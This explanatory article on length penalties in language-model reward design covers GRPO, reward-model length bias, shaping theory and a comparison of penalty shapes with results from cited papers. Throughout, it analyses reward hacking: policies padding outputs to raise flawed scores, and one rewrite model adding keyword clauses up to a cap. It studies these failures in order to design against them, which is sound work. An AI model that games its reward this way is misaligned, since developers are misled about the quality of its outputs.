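# Length and complexity penalties in reward design: saturating functions and hard caps

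## Why outputs grow longer in training, and what a size penalty is for

A length penalty is a term in a language model's training reward that lowers the reward for longer outputs. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Outputs often grow longer under this training, and some of the added text is of no use to the reader. A length penalty discourages such text. Some penalties level off as the output grows, others stay at zero until the output nears a limit, and a hard cap removes the reward for any output over a set length. Developers can also penalize other kinds of size, such as the number of items in a list, the number of steps in a solution, or the size of a program. The broader term for all of these is a complexity penalty.

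### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The model is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete output, sampled token by token from those probabilities. It ends when the policy produces an end marker or when the text reaches the *maximum generation length* set by the developers, finished or not. In a board game or a driving simulator, the environment normally determines when an attempt ends. For a language model, the policy's own probabilities mostly determine this, so training can change the length of outputs.

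The model usually receives its reward once, at the end of the rollout, and two kinds of scorer are common. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. People or another AI system choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and developers train the network to give that answer the higher score. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, where $r$ is the score. A *verifier* is a program that checks the answer, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code, and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

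Neither scorer penalizes length directly. Reinforcement learning can do so through the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens would earn a reward of about 0.61 instead of 1. But according to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1, so rewards don't shrink as outputs grow longer. They describe using a lower value to control length as largely unexplored.

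What remains is to turn rewards into changes in the policy. A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts, scores them all, and compares each score with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the *group-relative advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

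Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. An added KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself. The loop then repeats with new rollouts.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the advantage formula for a verifier that gives rewards of 0 or 1. If one of four rollouts is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. The standard deviation is then also zero,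 and *OR Else* (2026) puts a small floor under it to avoid dividing by zero. That paper also notes that the convention for computing the standard deviation matters. In the example with one right answer, dividing by G − 1 instead of G, the number of rollouts, raises the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.5 and lowers the right answer's advantage from 1.73 to 1.5.

This formula does not include length. If a 300-token answer and a 3,000-token answer to the same prompt are both right, every token in both answers gets the same advantage.

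### Where the extra length comes from

Outputs can grow in this loop for three reasons, and they call for different responses.

One cause of longer outputs is a reward model that gives higher scores to longer text more or less regardless of what the text contains. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that human judgments depend on many things, such as truth, tone and usefulness, but a reward model compresses them into a single number. That number preserves surface traits that went along with approval in the training data better than it preserves substance. Adding text is also easier than reasoning better, so optimisation makes longer outputs more likely. The result is *padding* in the strict sense, meaning added text that raises the reward without improving the answer.

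Training with a verifier can also lengthen outputs, even though the verifier doesn't reward length itself. Extra tokens give a policy room to reason and correct its mistakes, which, as Yang and colleagues note, can improve accuracy on hard tasks. Without a length penalty, training favors using a thousand more tokens to raise the success rate from 60% to 61%, though the gain may not be worth the computing cost. Some of the reasoning may also be unnecessary, because a verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't measure which steps led to it.

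There is some evidence that much of this text helps the model solve problems. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, compared an open model, Qwen3-30B, with ART, a version that other researchers had trained with a verifier and a length penalty. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the original solved 60.00% with an average of 6,595 tokens, while ART solved 51.25% with 5,599. ART thus used 15% fewer tokens and scored almost nine points lower, though the penalty training may have done harm beyond shortening the outputs. When Zhang and colleagues steered the original model towards shorter outputs during generation, without retraining it, it solved 54.17% with 5,611 tokens. AIME is a small test, so the three-point gap between the two shortened versions is weak evidence of a real difference, but both did clearly worse than the original.

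Some tasks, such as writing a proof or a working program, also need long answers, so average length rises legitimately when the training prompts include more of them. The right length is often unclear, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that for many queries the expected length is ill-defined unless the user states it.

A token count doesn't distinguish padding from useful length. Suppose three outputs are each 1,200 tokens long: a long-winded answer to a yes-or-no question, a solution to a competition problem that includes one wrong turn, and a program that passes its tests. A penalty that depends only on length is the same for all three. Identifying the padding requires knowing how good each output would have been if it were shorter, which takes a comparison of quality at equal length.

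### What the experiments on preference training found

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made roughly that comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against reward models on three sets of preference data: WebGPT (questions answered from the web), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). They used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of using the group average. They sorted the outputs from before and after training into bins by length, each 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. A rise within a bin could not come from outputs shifting to longer bins.

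They also trained the model on a reward that depended only on length, $1 - |L/L^* - 1|$, where $L$ is the length of the output and $L^*$ is a target length. The reward is highest when $L = L^*$. A panel of language models then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, where a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training on the reward model | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
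| Share of the reward gain that remained at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 outputs, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, but the starting outputs there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. Worse, a reward model fitted to thousands of human judgments did no better than a reward based only on length.

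The judges were language models, which favor long answers, but this bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained on length won 56% of comparisons with outputs averaging 118 tokens, while the longest-of-8 outputs averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training towards length had therefore changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspected the KL penalty was responsible, because repetitive filler would pull the policy far from its starting point, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the KL penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%. Even a reward for length alone can thus produce partly useful text, which makes padding harder to distinguish from content than the definition suggests.

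The preference data explain only a little of the bias. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among outputs for the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Fitting the reward model had turned a weak preference for length into a strong one. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar jump with a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one of their dialogue datasets, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long.

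Singhal and colleagues also tried a length penalty, adding $(1 - L/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $L$ is the output's length, $N$ is a length they did not want outputs to exceed, and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of the spread of rewards. On RLCD, the average output length fell from 94 tokens to 72, and the judges preferred the shorter answers to the unpenalised ones 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, the reward did not rise during training.

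That 44% is hard to interpret because the judges themselves favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a measure that tries to correct for this, the *length-controlled win rate*, which estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers to a baseline's if both were equally long. The method fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model, the prompt and the difference in length (with an effect that levels off as the difference grows), then sets the length term to zero. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for concise and then for verbose answers, its raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected score can still be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, varying the requested length moved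 a model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

The models and reward models of 2023 are obsolete, and the exact percentages no longer apply, but the pattern persists. Chat models' outputs have doubled in length under an unpenalised reward, and they grow similarly when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of graded criteria. The surveys of 2026 mostly add a wider framing rather than new measurements. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats length bias as one symptom of a general tension between the reward that developers can compute and the quality they want, which relates it to other reward failures rather than to PPO alone. The larger change is that much training now uses verifiers, and under a verifier a longer output can no longer be assumed to be padded. The AIME comparison shows what can be lost when a penalty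 makes that assumption.

### Why a penalty has to change which output is best

Adding terms to a reward is an old practice known as reward shaping, and much of its theory concerns how to do it without changing what counts as the best behaviour. The worry was a practical one. A learner that received a bonus for progress while it was being taught to ride a bicycle towards a goal took to riding in a loop, collecting the bonus for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such guidance safely. Assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for each step from $s$ to $s'$ add

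$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When these terms are summed over a whole rollout, with each discounted by its position, the intermediate potentials cancel. If finished outputs have potential zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. For a language model the starting state is the prompt, so every answer to a prompt receives the same bonus and the ranking of answers does not change. Single steps around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no policy can raise its total bonus by looping.

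Potential-based shaping is therefore useless for making outputs shorter. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential drops by 0.0001 with every token written. Each token then lowers the reward by 0.0001, as a length penalty would. But the potential has to return to zero at the end, so the last step adds back the full amount deducted, which is 0.2 for a 2,000-token answer.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the theorem's converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task (rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is harmless). Bonuses for each step of work are a common source of this problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that they can favour longer attempts and delayed endings, the opposite of a length penalty's effect.

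A real length penalty also falls outside the safe form, by design. Suppose the reward is the verifier's 0 or 1 minus α for each token, and a policy can answer a type of problem in a short style, which uses 200 tokens and is right 70% of the time, or a long style, which uses 2,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time. Without a penalty, the long style is better, 0.80 against 0.70. With α = 0.0001, the short style averages 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 and the long style 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the best policy is now the one that is wrong more often. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the developer would rather save 1,800 tokens or gain 10 percentage points of accuracy. The choice of α sets that tradeoff, and the two styles break even at α ≈ 0.000056.

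Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. They propose using a prediction of the remaining length as a potential, which would reward tokens that bring the ending nearer and might speed up learning without making short answers more valuable. Short answers are guaranteed to gain no extra value only if the predictor stays fixed while the policy trains, and they have not yet trained a policy this way. A developer who wants to trade some quality for shorter outputs has to put a penalty for length into the objective itself.

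A length penalty is appealing for padding, because cutting it loses no quality. But if 500 tokens of filler add 0.2 to a reward model's score, α must exceed 0.0004 for the filler to lower the total reward. At that rate, the extra 1,800 tokens in the longer of the two styles above would add 0.72 to its penalty and only 0.10 to its accuracy. A flat per-token penalty just large enough to remove the filler would also remove the useful reasoning.

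## The shapes a penalty can take, and what each does to padding

Designers can penalize every token equally. To remove filler without losing useful reasoning, they can instead cap the total penalty, apply no penalty until an output is suspiciously long, or penalize each additional token less than the last.

The effect of a penalty's shape depends on its bound and its marginal penalty. The *bound* is the most the penalty can subtract from the reward, and it determines whether a long correct answer can score lower than a wrong one. The *marginal penalty* is the additional penalty for one more token at a given length, and it determines whether writing that token raises or lowers the policy's reward.

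### Eight shapes

In the table, L is the output's length in tokens, P is the upper limit on the penalty, and T is a threshold. The other letters set how steep or wide the curve is.

| Shape | Penalty at length L | Bound | Marginal penalty | Where it is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\alpha L$ | none | $\alpha$ | nowhere |
| Linear with a ceiling | $\min(\alpha L, P)$ | $P$ | $\alpha$, then 0 | beyond $P/\alpha$ tokens |
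| Step | 0 up to $T$, then $P$ | $P$ | 0, with a jump of $P$ at $T$ | everywhere except at $T$ |
| Ramp | 0 up to $T$, then $P(L-T)/w$, then $P$ from $T+w$ | $P$ | $P/w$ on the slope, 0 elsewhere | below $T$ and above $T+w$ |
| Sigmoid | $P\,\sigma(z)$, with $z=(L-m)/s$ and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ | $P$ | $(P/s)\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, at most $P/4s$ | nearly, far below and far above $m$ |
| Exponential | $P(1-e^{-L/k})$ | $P$ | $(P/k)\,e^{-L/k}$ | nearly, beyond a few times $k$ |
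| Hyperbolic | $PL/(L+k)$ | $P$ | $Pk/(L+k)^2$ | nearly, at long lengths |
| Inverse power | $\alpha(1-L^{-\gamma})$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha\gamma/L^{\gamma+1}$ | nearly, at long lengths |

The inverse power usually appears as a bonus of $\alpha/L^\gamma$ for short answers, where γ is an exponent, not the discount factor. The table shows it as a penalty relative to a one-token answer, which leaves the differences between outputs unchanged. The last three shapes are *saturating functions*, which rise towards a limit without reaching it.

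Two correct rollouts that both lie where the penalty is flat earn the same reward, so the policy has no reason to prefer the shorter one. With a step at 4,000 tokens, if a policy's outputs run from 3,500 to 4,500 tokens, correct outputs below the step score higher than correct ones above it. If the outputs all run from 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, they all receive the same penalty P, and the policy has no incentive to shorten them. Below the threshold of a step or a ramp, the penalty is usually flat on purpose, because the designer doesn't mind outputs of that length. The ramp in the training algorithm DAPO, for instance, starts only near the length limit.

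Saturating penalties flatten at different speeds, though never completely. With P = 0.5 and k = 500, the exponential and hyperbolic penalties both initially grow by 0.001 per token. At 2,000 tokens, the next token adds about 0.00002 to the exponential penalty and 0.00004 to the hyperbolic one. At 8,000 tokens, the next token adds 0.0000035 to the hyperbolic penalty but only about a ten-billionth to the exponential one, which is effectively zero.

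A curve can also bend the other way, so that each further token adds a larger penalty than the last. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) plots one such curve, $\sqrt{1-L/L_{\max}}$, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the maximum length.

### When the reward pays for padding

In this hypothetical example, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, but a flawed scorer also adds 0.0002 for every token, regardless of content. Without a penalty, 5,000 tokens of filler add as much reward as answering correctly.

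Suppose the designer subtracts the hyperbolic penalty 0.5L/(L + 500). Its marginal penalty, 250/(L + 500)², is larger than the 0.0002 per token that the flaw adds only up to about 618 tokens. Below that length, cutting a token raises the reward, and above it, adding one does. A policy that starts with 400-token outputs will therefore drift shorter, while one that starts at 1,000 tokens will drift longer. The longer outputs keep growing even though the penalty on 1,000 tokens (0.33) is larger than the reward the flaw adds for them (0.20), because training responds to the difference in reward between a 1,000-token output and a 1,100-token one.

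The gain from the flaw equals the penalty at 2,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, pure filler gains 1.60 from the flaw and loses only 0.47 to the penalty, for a net reward of about 1.13. A correct answer of 300 tokens nets 0.87, so the policy earns more by producing filler than by solving the problem.

A higher ceiling delays this but can't prevent it, because a flaw that keeps adding reward with every token will eventually outgrow any bounded penalty. With a ceiling of 5 instead of 0.5, each extra token of padding raises the net reward after about 3,036 tokens, and the total gain from padding matches the total penalty at 24,500. But under this ceiling a correct answer of 500 tokens would lose 2.5, far more than the reward for being correct.

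A linear penalty can remove the incentive to pad. At 0.0003 per token, each token of filler lowers the net reward by 0.0001, however long the output is. The penalty also lowers the reward for long correct answers. A correct answer of L tokens nets 1 − 0.0001L, so beyond 10,000 tokens it scores below an empty output. If the designer later stops the scorer from rewarding length but leaves the penalty in place, that threshold drops to 3,333 tokens.

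A penalty can also start at a threshold. If outputs over 4,000 tokens earn nothing and shorter ones aren't penalized, the best output is a correct answer padded to exactly 4,000 tokens, which earns 1.8. If the penalty instead rises from 0 to 1 between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, each extra token in that range reduces the reward by 0.001, five times what the flaw adds, so padding stops at 3,000. Above 4,000 tokens the penalty stays at 1, and padding raises the reward again. By 8,000 tokens the reward is back to its level at 3,000, so the ramp needs to be combined with a hard limit on length.

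The square-root curve above has no flat stretch. When it is added to the same flawed reward, with a maximum length of 4,000 tokens, padding stops growing at about 2,440 tokens. Its marginal penalty rises with length, so outputs settle where the penalty for another token starts to exceed the reward the flaw gives for it. In all the saturating shapes, the marginal penalty falls with length, so outputs shorter than that point shrink and longer ones grow.

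Padding up to a cap has happened in practice. *CoRe* (2026) reports on a model trained to rewrite video-search queries under a length cap. The policy learned to append clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant, because the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to rewrites with broader keyword coverage. These clauses fitted within the cap, where length carried no penalty. The remedy multiplied the reward by $\min(L_{\text{target}}/L,\,1)^{\lambda}$, which equals 1 up to a target length and then falls with every extra token as an inverse power of length. A second factor dealt with rewrites that the cap had cut off.

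The hyperbolic penalty works much better if the scorer's bonus for length also levels off. Suppose the scorer adds 0.4L/(L + 500) instead of 0.0002 per token. The net effect of length is then −0.1L/(L + 500), so the penalty outweighs the bonus at every length, both in total and for each added token. This case is plausible, since Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues also assume in their length-controlled win rate that the effect of length on a judge levels off.

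The two curves do have to level off at a similar rate, though. If the flaw adds 0.4L/(L + 2,000) to the reward, the total penalty is still larger at every length, but beyond about 1,400 tokens each extra token gains more from the flaw than it loses to the penalty. The net effect of length reaches its lowest point there, at −0.20, and then climbs back towards −0.10. Outputs that are already long would keep growing, even though a very short output would score higher. A designer who chooses a saturating penalty is therefore guessing the shape of the flaw as well as its size.

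### A linear charge against credit that levels off

When the reward comes from a verifier, padding doesn't raise it, and a much smaller linear penalty can be enough. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtracted $\alpha L/L_{\max}$ from the reward, with α = 0.1 and a maximum length of 4,096 tokens, or about 0.000024 per token. Because generation stops at the maximum length, the penalty can never exceed 0.1, while a correct answer adds 0.9 to the reward and correct formatting adds 0.1. They trained three models on mathematics problems using GRPO, with and without the penalty, and tested them on the 500 problems in MATH500.

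| Model | Before training | Trained without the charge | Trained with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.4%, 1,977 tokens | 68.2%, 686 tokens | 71.4%, 496 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2%, 1,109 tokens | 70.0%, 672 tokens | 71.2%, 405 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6%, 5,770 tokens | 77.2%, 1,929 tokens | 80.4%, 1,105 tokens |

The penalty cut length by 28% to 43% compared with training without it. Accuracy rose by one to three points, which could be noise on a test of this size, but there is no sign that it fell. For the DeepSeek model, much of the shortening came from training under the 4,096-token limit, before any penalty applied.

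A second experiment used a step penalty. The prompt specified a long, moderate or short answer, and a correct answer lost 0.3 if it exceeded half the maximum length for moderate requests, or a quarter for short ones. Wrong answers received the linear penalty, so that the model would not waste tokens on problems it could not solve. Both correct and wrong answers became shorter. A step of 0.3 is small enough that an overlong correct answer still earns more reward than a wrong one.

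Linear penalties are also used to correct reward models. *CoLD* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the length from the score of a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution instead of the final answer. It also adds a learned correction, because length bias in these models also comes from redundant phrasing and wordy transitions that a token count only partly captures.

The objections to linear penalties concern hard problems. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may learn to stop early to reduce the penalty instead of finishing the solution. It also argues that no single penalty suits problems that need very different lengths. *Not All Tokens Matter* makes the objection more formally. If accuracy rises with length until a length L* and then stays level, accuracy minus the penalty λL is highest where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy.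 That point comes before L*, so any positive penalty reduces accuracy.

How much it gives up depends on the curve. As a second hypothetical example, let the credit for an answer of n tokens be $1-e^{-n/t}$, which rises quickly and then levels off, and let each token cost c. This turns the earlier design around, since the credit now saturates and the cost is linear. The policy maximizes

$$1-e^{-n/t}-cn$$

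The slope is zero where $e^{-n/t}/t=c$, which gives

$$n=t\,\ln\frac{1}{ct}$$

With t = 500 and c = 0.0002, the best length is about 1,151 tokens, where the credit is 0.90 and the cost is 0.23, for a net reward of 0.67. The crossing point is a stable peak here because every further token lowers the net reward, which falls to 0.20 by 4,000 tokens.

Mistakes in c also have only a mild effect on the best length. Doubling c shortens the best answer by t ln 2, or about 347 tokens, and halving it lengthens the answer by the same amount. But once c reaches 1/t, which is 0.002 here, the penalty for the first token exceeds the reward it adds, so the best output is empty. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* describes the same danger.

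The formula also shows why the policy loses more credit on hard problems. At the best length the credit is exactly 1 − ct, so the policy loses a share ct of the available credit. With t = 500, that is 10%. For a harder problem with t = 2,000, the same per-token penalty makes the best length about 1,833 tokens, and the policy loses 40% of the credit. To avoid this, a designer would have to lower the per-token penalty on problems that need more tokens.

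### Charging less for long answers

One way to do that is to measure each answer against others to the same problem. Arora and Zanette's sigmoid penalty, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out, gives a correct answer

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

and a wrong answer 0. The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to that prompt. A correct answer of average length loses half of α, and one that is two standard deviations longer loses 88% of it. The sigmoid's center moves with the policy, so outputs that shrink together don't end up on its flat lower end. With α below 1, every correct answer also outscores every wrong one.

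*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* credits this standardization with protecting the long reasoning that hard problems need. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, argue that it suppresses such reasoning. The two papers judge it by different standards. Under a fixed penalty per token, a gap of 3,000 tokens between two answers produces a penalty difference ten times as large as a gap of 300 does, and standardization removes that disparity. The spread of penalties is then as wide among 10,000-token answers as among 500-token answers, but Ling and colleagues want it to be much narrower for the longer answers.

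Their alternative is the Powered Length Penalty, an inverse power. A correct answer earns

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}$$

and a wrong one earns 0. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer earns 1.40 at 100 tokens, 1.20 at 400, 1.10 at 1,600 and 1.04 at 10,000. Going from 100 to 400 tokens costs 0.20, while going from 1,600 to 10,000 costs 0.06.

To compare easy and hard problems, they worked out the variance of this reward when lengths are spread evenly between a and b. For α = 1 and γ = 0.5 it is

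$$\frac{\ln b-\ln a}{b-a}-\frac{4}{(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2}$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.0048 for correct answers of 300 to 600 tokens and 0.00056 for correct answers of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens. The second figure is less than an eighth of the first, although the range of lengths is ten times wider. On a hard problem, then, correctness accounts for nearly all the difference in reward between rollouts.

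The "1 +" widens the gap between correct and wrong answers. Most length penalties subtract from 1, so rewards for correct answers might run from 0.6 to 1. The Powered Length Penalty adds a bonus to 1 instead, so the same spread would run from 1 to 1.4, and a correct answer always earns more than 1. A strong subtracted penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer towards 0, where it is hardly better than the reward for a wrong one.

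Ling and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models on 3,200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. (They tried GRPO and gave it up because outputs shrank too fast.) For the 7-billion-parameter model they report these results:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
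|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 92.4%, 4,141 tokens | 54.7%, 12,816 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's sigmoid | 89.2%, 226 tokens | 90.7%, 2,329 tokens | 48.7%, 9,721 tokens |
| Powered Length Penalty, α = 4 | 90.1%, 218 tokens | 91.3%, 1,906 tokens | 55.7%, 9,056 tokens |
| Powered Length Penalty, α = 10 | 87.6%, 133 tokens | 78.9%, 816 tokens | 42.3%, 7,242 tokens |

At α = 4, the model used 29% fewer tokens on the hardest test without losing accuracy, and 87% fewer on GSM8K with a loss of 2.5 points. One trained model kept its separate thinking passage in 26 of 1,319 GSM8K answers, 162 of 500 MATH500 answers, and all 30 AIME answers. That looks like the intended behavior, with little reasoning on easy problems and plenty on hard ones.

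However, the experiment is weaker evidence for the shape than it seems. All the training problems were easy, and generation stopped at 2,000 tokens, so the gentle treatment of 7,000- or 10,000-token answers could not have affected training. The AIME result shows that habits learned on short problems carried over with little damage at α = 4, but lowered the model's AIME score by 12 points at α = 10.

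The comparison with the sigmoid is also somewhat uneven, because Ling and colleagues tried seven values of α for their own penalty on each model and four for the sigmoid. Their main results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model combine the best settings, taking GSM8K and AIME from α = 5 and MATH500 from α = 2. With α = 2 throughout, the model scored 86.2% on GSM8K, 85.1% on MATH500 and 33.3% on AIME, close to the combined figures, but it used 593 tokens on GSM8K instead of 411. These scores were still higher than the original model's 76.5%, 82.9% and 27.7%.

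Discounting produces the exponential shape. With discount factor γ, a correct answer of L tokens earns $\gamma^L$, which equals $e^{-L/k}$ with k close to 1/(1 − γ). A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* gives this as one reason for considering discounting safer than a per-token penalty.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a discount factor γ close enough to 1, the best policy maximizes correctness and uses the shortest of the equally correct strategies. In its experiments on mathematics problems, discounted models matched the accuracy of undiscounted ones with shorter answers. However, the γ reported for each model and dataset is the value that gave the shortest answers without reducing training accuracy. The experiments therefore show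 that a discount can shorten answers without harming accuracy, but finding the right γ requires a search.

A heavier discount lowers accuracy. *ProCredit* (2026) studied agents that solve tasks over many turns and calls the effect of discounting a "length tax". Adding a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of earlier turns by a fraction 1 − γ of the rewards still to come. At γ = 0.95 that is 5% per turn, so a success that arrives after 30 turns keeps only about a fifth of its value. The discounted models used fewer turns and lost accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks. Under exponential discounting, each added step removes less reward than the one before, but always the same share of what is left.

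A designer who has a reference answer can apply the exponential penalty only to the excess length. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) applies no penalty until an output is more than five words longer than a human-written simplification. Beyond that, it multiplies the reward by a factor that decays exponentially with the excess relative to the reference's length. The designer doesn't have to guess how long a text should be, but every training example needs a reference.

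### Plateaus and ceilings in practice

Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*, compared reward shapes directly. They trained two models of about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it, to summarize news articles at a requested length. The request could be an exact length, an approximate length, a maximum, a minimum or a range. Targets in English ranged from 50 to 150 words. They varied only the reward, which depended only on length.

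Let D be the number of words by which a summary breaks the instruction. The four rewards were:

- **Threshold:** 1 if D = 0, otherwise 0.
- **Plateau:** −D, so every summary that obeys the instruction earns the same maximum.
- **Linear:** −D outside the permitted range, and inside it a charge of 0.5 for each word by which the summary falls too far from the target.
- **Exponential:** the same two distances, but with rewards of $e^{-0.01D}$ outside the range and $e^{-0.005P}$ inside it, where P is the distance from the target beyond a 10% margin.

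When the instruction is "within 100 words", a 50-word summary earns the full plateau reward, but the linear and exponential rewards penalize it for being 40 words short of 90. The English test set had 1,000 articles, 200 for each kind of instruction.

| Reward | Llama: obeyed the instruction | Llama: average D, in words | Llama: obeyed "within" | Gemma: obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
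| No training | 34.1% | 21.2 | 99.0% | 39.9% |
| Threshold | 49.9% | 9.9 | 95.5% | 47.7% |
| Plateau | 70.5% | 1.7 | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Linear | 59.6% | 2.4 | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| Exponential | 61.2% | 2.1 | 61.5% | 57.4% |

Models learned least from the threshold reward. On Japanese articles, the models trained with it did slightly worse than the untrained ones, at 28.6% against 29.8% for Llama and 28.4% against 28.9% for Gemma. At least part of the reason is that the threshold reward gives every miss the same score, zero. The untrained Llama followed instructions to write exactly n words only 0.5% of the time, so nearly every group of four rollouts earned four zeros and gave no learning signal. Training with the threshold reward raised that rate only to 1.0%, while the plateau reward, which distinguishes a near miss from a large one, raised it to 8.0%.

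Fujikoshi and Okadome expected the linear and exponential rewards to beat the plateau, because those two still score outputs differently within the permitted range, but the results were mixed. Llama followed the most instructions with the plateau reward. Gemma did slightly better with the exponential reward in English and clearly better in Japanese (43.4% against 40.1%).

The "within" instructions show how each shape affects length near a limit. Under the plateau, Llama's summaries averaged about 19 words below the 90% mark and rarely went over. Under the exponential, they clustered close to the limit, and 38.5% exceeded it, by about five words on average. The exponential has no sharp drop at the limit, and one extra word lowers the reward by only 1%. A designer who wants summaries to fill the space might accept that, but the plateau kept outputs short much more reliably.

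None of the four rewards measured content. One summary from the model trained with the exponential reward stayed within its 60-word limit but invented the age of a woman who had died in a rafting accident. It also said her family was appealing the verdict, when the convicted men were the ones who could appeal. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between shapes may not repeat. The experiment also had no flawed scorer that gave higher scores for extra words, so it shows which shapes are easy to learn from but not which ones prevent padding.

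*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) made a similar comparison for reasoning, between a length reward that rises up to a target of 87 tokens and then falls, and one that is flat up to the target and then falls. Answers averaged 135 tokens with the first and 94 with the second. Below the target, the flat reward gives the policy no incentive to shorten or lengthen its answers.

A ceiling on the penalty can also be set too high to have any effect. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) penalizes long turns in successful attempts by multi-turn agents. Turns of up to 2,000 tokens are not penalized. Beyond that the penalty grows, approaching 0.1 near 5,000 tokens and reaching at most 0.2 for longer turns. The penalties are averaged over all turns and the result is capped at 0.3, but the average can't exceed 0.2, so the cap never applies. The averaging has more effect than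 the cap, because an agent can halve its penalty by following a 5,000-token turn with a short one.

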